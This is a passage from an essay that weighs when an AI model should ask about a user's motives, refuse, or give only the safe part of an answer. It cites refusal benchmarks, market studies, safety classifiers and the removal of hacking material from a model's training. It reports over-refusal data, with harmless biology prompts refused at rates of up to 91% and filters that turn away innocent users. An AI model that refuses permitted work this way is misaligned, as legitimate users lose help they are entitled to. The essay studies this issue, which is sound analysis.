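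In other ways the calculation is unfair to questions. If 30 of the 50 determined users admitted their aim and the assistant refused them, the limit would rise to 6.4. The calculation also leaves out ambivalent users who would have gone ahead without help but stop because of the question. That could be a real benefit, but an assistant can get it by asking the question while refusing to give the method.

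Adding up benefits and harms also hides who receives them. Legitimate users get the convenience, while other people's partners bear the risk without agreeing to it. Someone who thinks this is unfair will want a lower limit than the calculation gives.

### Asking while withholding the method

The limit applies only if the assistant gives the method after asking its question. If it asks but gives only material that is useless to someone set on harm, h is close to zero and the condition holds however bad the misuse would have been. A determined user can still lie but gains nothing by it. This is the kind of answer that safe-completion training is meant to produce, with a question added.

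Giving only the safe part of the answer leaves legitimate users with less help. Suppose that part is worth 40% of full help to them. Out of 1,000 senders, the 800 legitimate ones each lose 0.6b, or 480b in total. Giving full help after the question would avoid that loss but add harm of 155h, so withholding is better once h is more than about 3.1 times b. An assistant that can give a useful partial answer should therefore withhold the full method at a lower level of harm than one that can only refuse completely.

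How much refusals hurt innocent users also depends on how well a developer separates harmless requests from dangerous ones. *RefusalBench* tested AI models on biology research prompts, some harmless and some clearly dangerous. Nine models refused at least 95% of the dangerous prompts, but their refusal rates for harmless ones ranged from 3% for Grok 4.20 to 91% for Kimi K2.6. Developers can therefore avoid refusing many innocent people by judging the content of requests better, without asking about motives. This helps less with the phone message, because the person with permission and the controlling partner type the same words.

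### Where refused users can go

Because h counts only extra harm, it shrinks when determined users can get the same help elsewhere, as they often can. In May 2026, the 19 models in *RefusalBench* refused between 0.1% and 94.6% of the same prompts.

In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, a London School of Economics study, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) examined how refusals affect which model people choose and whether they make risky requests. They used data from LMArena, where people enter a prompt, compare two models' replies and pick the one they prefer. They used these choices to estimate how much users value good answers and how users respond to the chance of a refusal. Proprietary models gave better answers and held larger market shares, but they refused more, which allowed weaker open-source models to compete for risky prompts.

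This result supports the idea that refusals send some users to other models, but it doesn't show how much harm follows. People choosing between replies on a comparison site may be curious or testing the models, and a risky prompt can have an innocent purpose. The result also suggests that people who switch models may have to accept worse answers.

Worse answers hinder some kinds of misuse. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint British and American government evaluation of Kimi K3, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. It helped with offensive hacking tasks without objecting, but was much less capable at them than the leading American models. For other kinds of misuse, an assistant's willingness to help matters more than its skill. In ISD's *Radicalisation in closed loops* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to extremist ideas,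 the fringe assistant Gab.ai gave high-risk replies in 162 of 180 cases, compared with about one in 30 for mainstream systems.

Suppose a determined user would succeed 60% of the time with help from a capable but strict model, and 40% of the time with help from a weaker model that never refuses. If everyone the strict model refused switched to the weaker one, refusing would prevent the harm in only 20% of cases. Refusing would then be better than asking and helping only if the full harm exceeded about 26 times b, rather than 5.2 times b. As open-weight models improve, refusals by the leading companies prevent less harm.

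One company's willingness to help doesn't mean that others should. If every company helped because another one would, the help would be available everywhere, including from the most capable models. Governments could require every model to be equally strict, but Kireyev and Vitorino estimate that uniform rules could concentrate the market further in favour of proprietary models. New rules also wouldn't affect models that people have already downloaded.

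### Barriers that don't depend on the answer

Developers counter determined misuse mainly with measures that work whatever the user claims. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them. Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until it could improve its classifiers, which are filters that look for signs of misuse. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), the company had found that these filters were not yet good enough for more capable models.

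Filters can also turn away innocent people. *RefusalBench* found that using a model through Anthropic's service raised the odds of a refusal about 21-fold. Almost all of those refusals carried the same safety-policy code, and the paper attributes the effect more to the service around the models than to the models themselves.

A company can't rely on filters of this kind once people run a model on their own computers. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, therefore removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing it in October 2026. In the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with the material solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version solved 81%, and the earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Removing the material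 lowered the score far less than the general improvement since Kimi K3 had raised it.

Other barriers lie outside AI. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, which argues against relying on model safeguards alone, mentions banks that block transactions and suppliers that control the ingredients of weapons. The lock on the partner's phone is a similar barrier, and none of these depend on the user telling the truth.

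### Three requests, from the gravest to the slightest

Suppose that someone wants technical help that could contribute to a weapon capable of killing thousands, and that only one user in a million is determined to misuse it, while the rest are legitimate. Then h, the expected loss for each determined user, can be up to a million times b. If b is an hour of a researcher's time, the limit is a million hours. Suppose also that the help would lead one determined user in a hundred to carry out an attack that killed 10,000 people, each with 40 years left to live. The expected loss for each determined user would be about 35 million hours, or 35 times the limit. Even if nine in ten of them could get equally good help elsewhere, the loss would be 3.5 times the limit.

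Adding a question doesn't make full help acceptable here, because the example includes no ambivalent users whom it might dissuade. A determined user who is asked for a reason can simply give one. The assistant should refuse the dangerous part outright. If the user talks about wanting to kill people, the assistant may still ask what has happened, but it should withhold the information whatever the answer.

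Spying on a partner does far less damage, but the benefit of full help is also small, because someone with permission can usually ask the partner to unlock the phone. If the harm is 20 times that benefit, it exceeds the limit of 16 in the main example, so even a perfect question wouldn't justify supplying the method. If the harm is only five times the benefit, it is just within the limit of 5.2, but withholding the method would still be better as long as the rest of the answer kept 40% of its value.

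Asking a question while withholding the requested help therefore works well in this case. A survivor of abuse who fears that a partner is tracking them needs help with their own phone, and the assistant can give that help in full.

The third request is "Write to my boss that I've got a cold and can't come in today." Perhaps only half the senders are ill, as in the fourth row of the table, where the limit without a question is only 1.0. But anyone can write that message in a minute, so the assistant's help adds almost no harm, and h might be a tenth of b. The assistant should write the message. Asking "Are you really ill?" would annoy people with colds, and those without would say yes anyway.

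If the user volunteers that they are well and want to watch a match, the assistant could ask once, "What would happen if you asked for the day off?" and then accept the answer. A lie to an employer can be much more serious. If a mechanic wants a message confirming a brake inspection that never took place, the assistant should refuse to write it, whatever the mechanic says in reply to a question, because someone could die.
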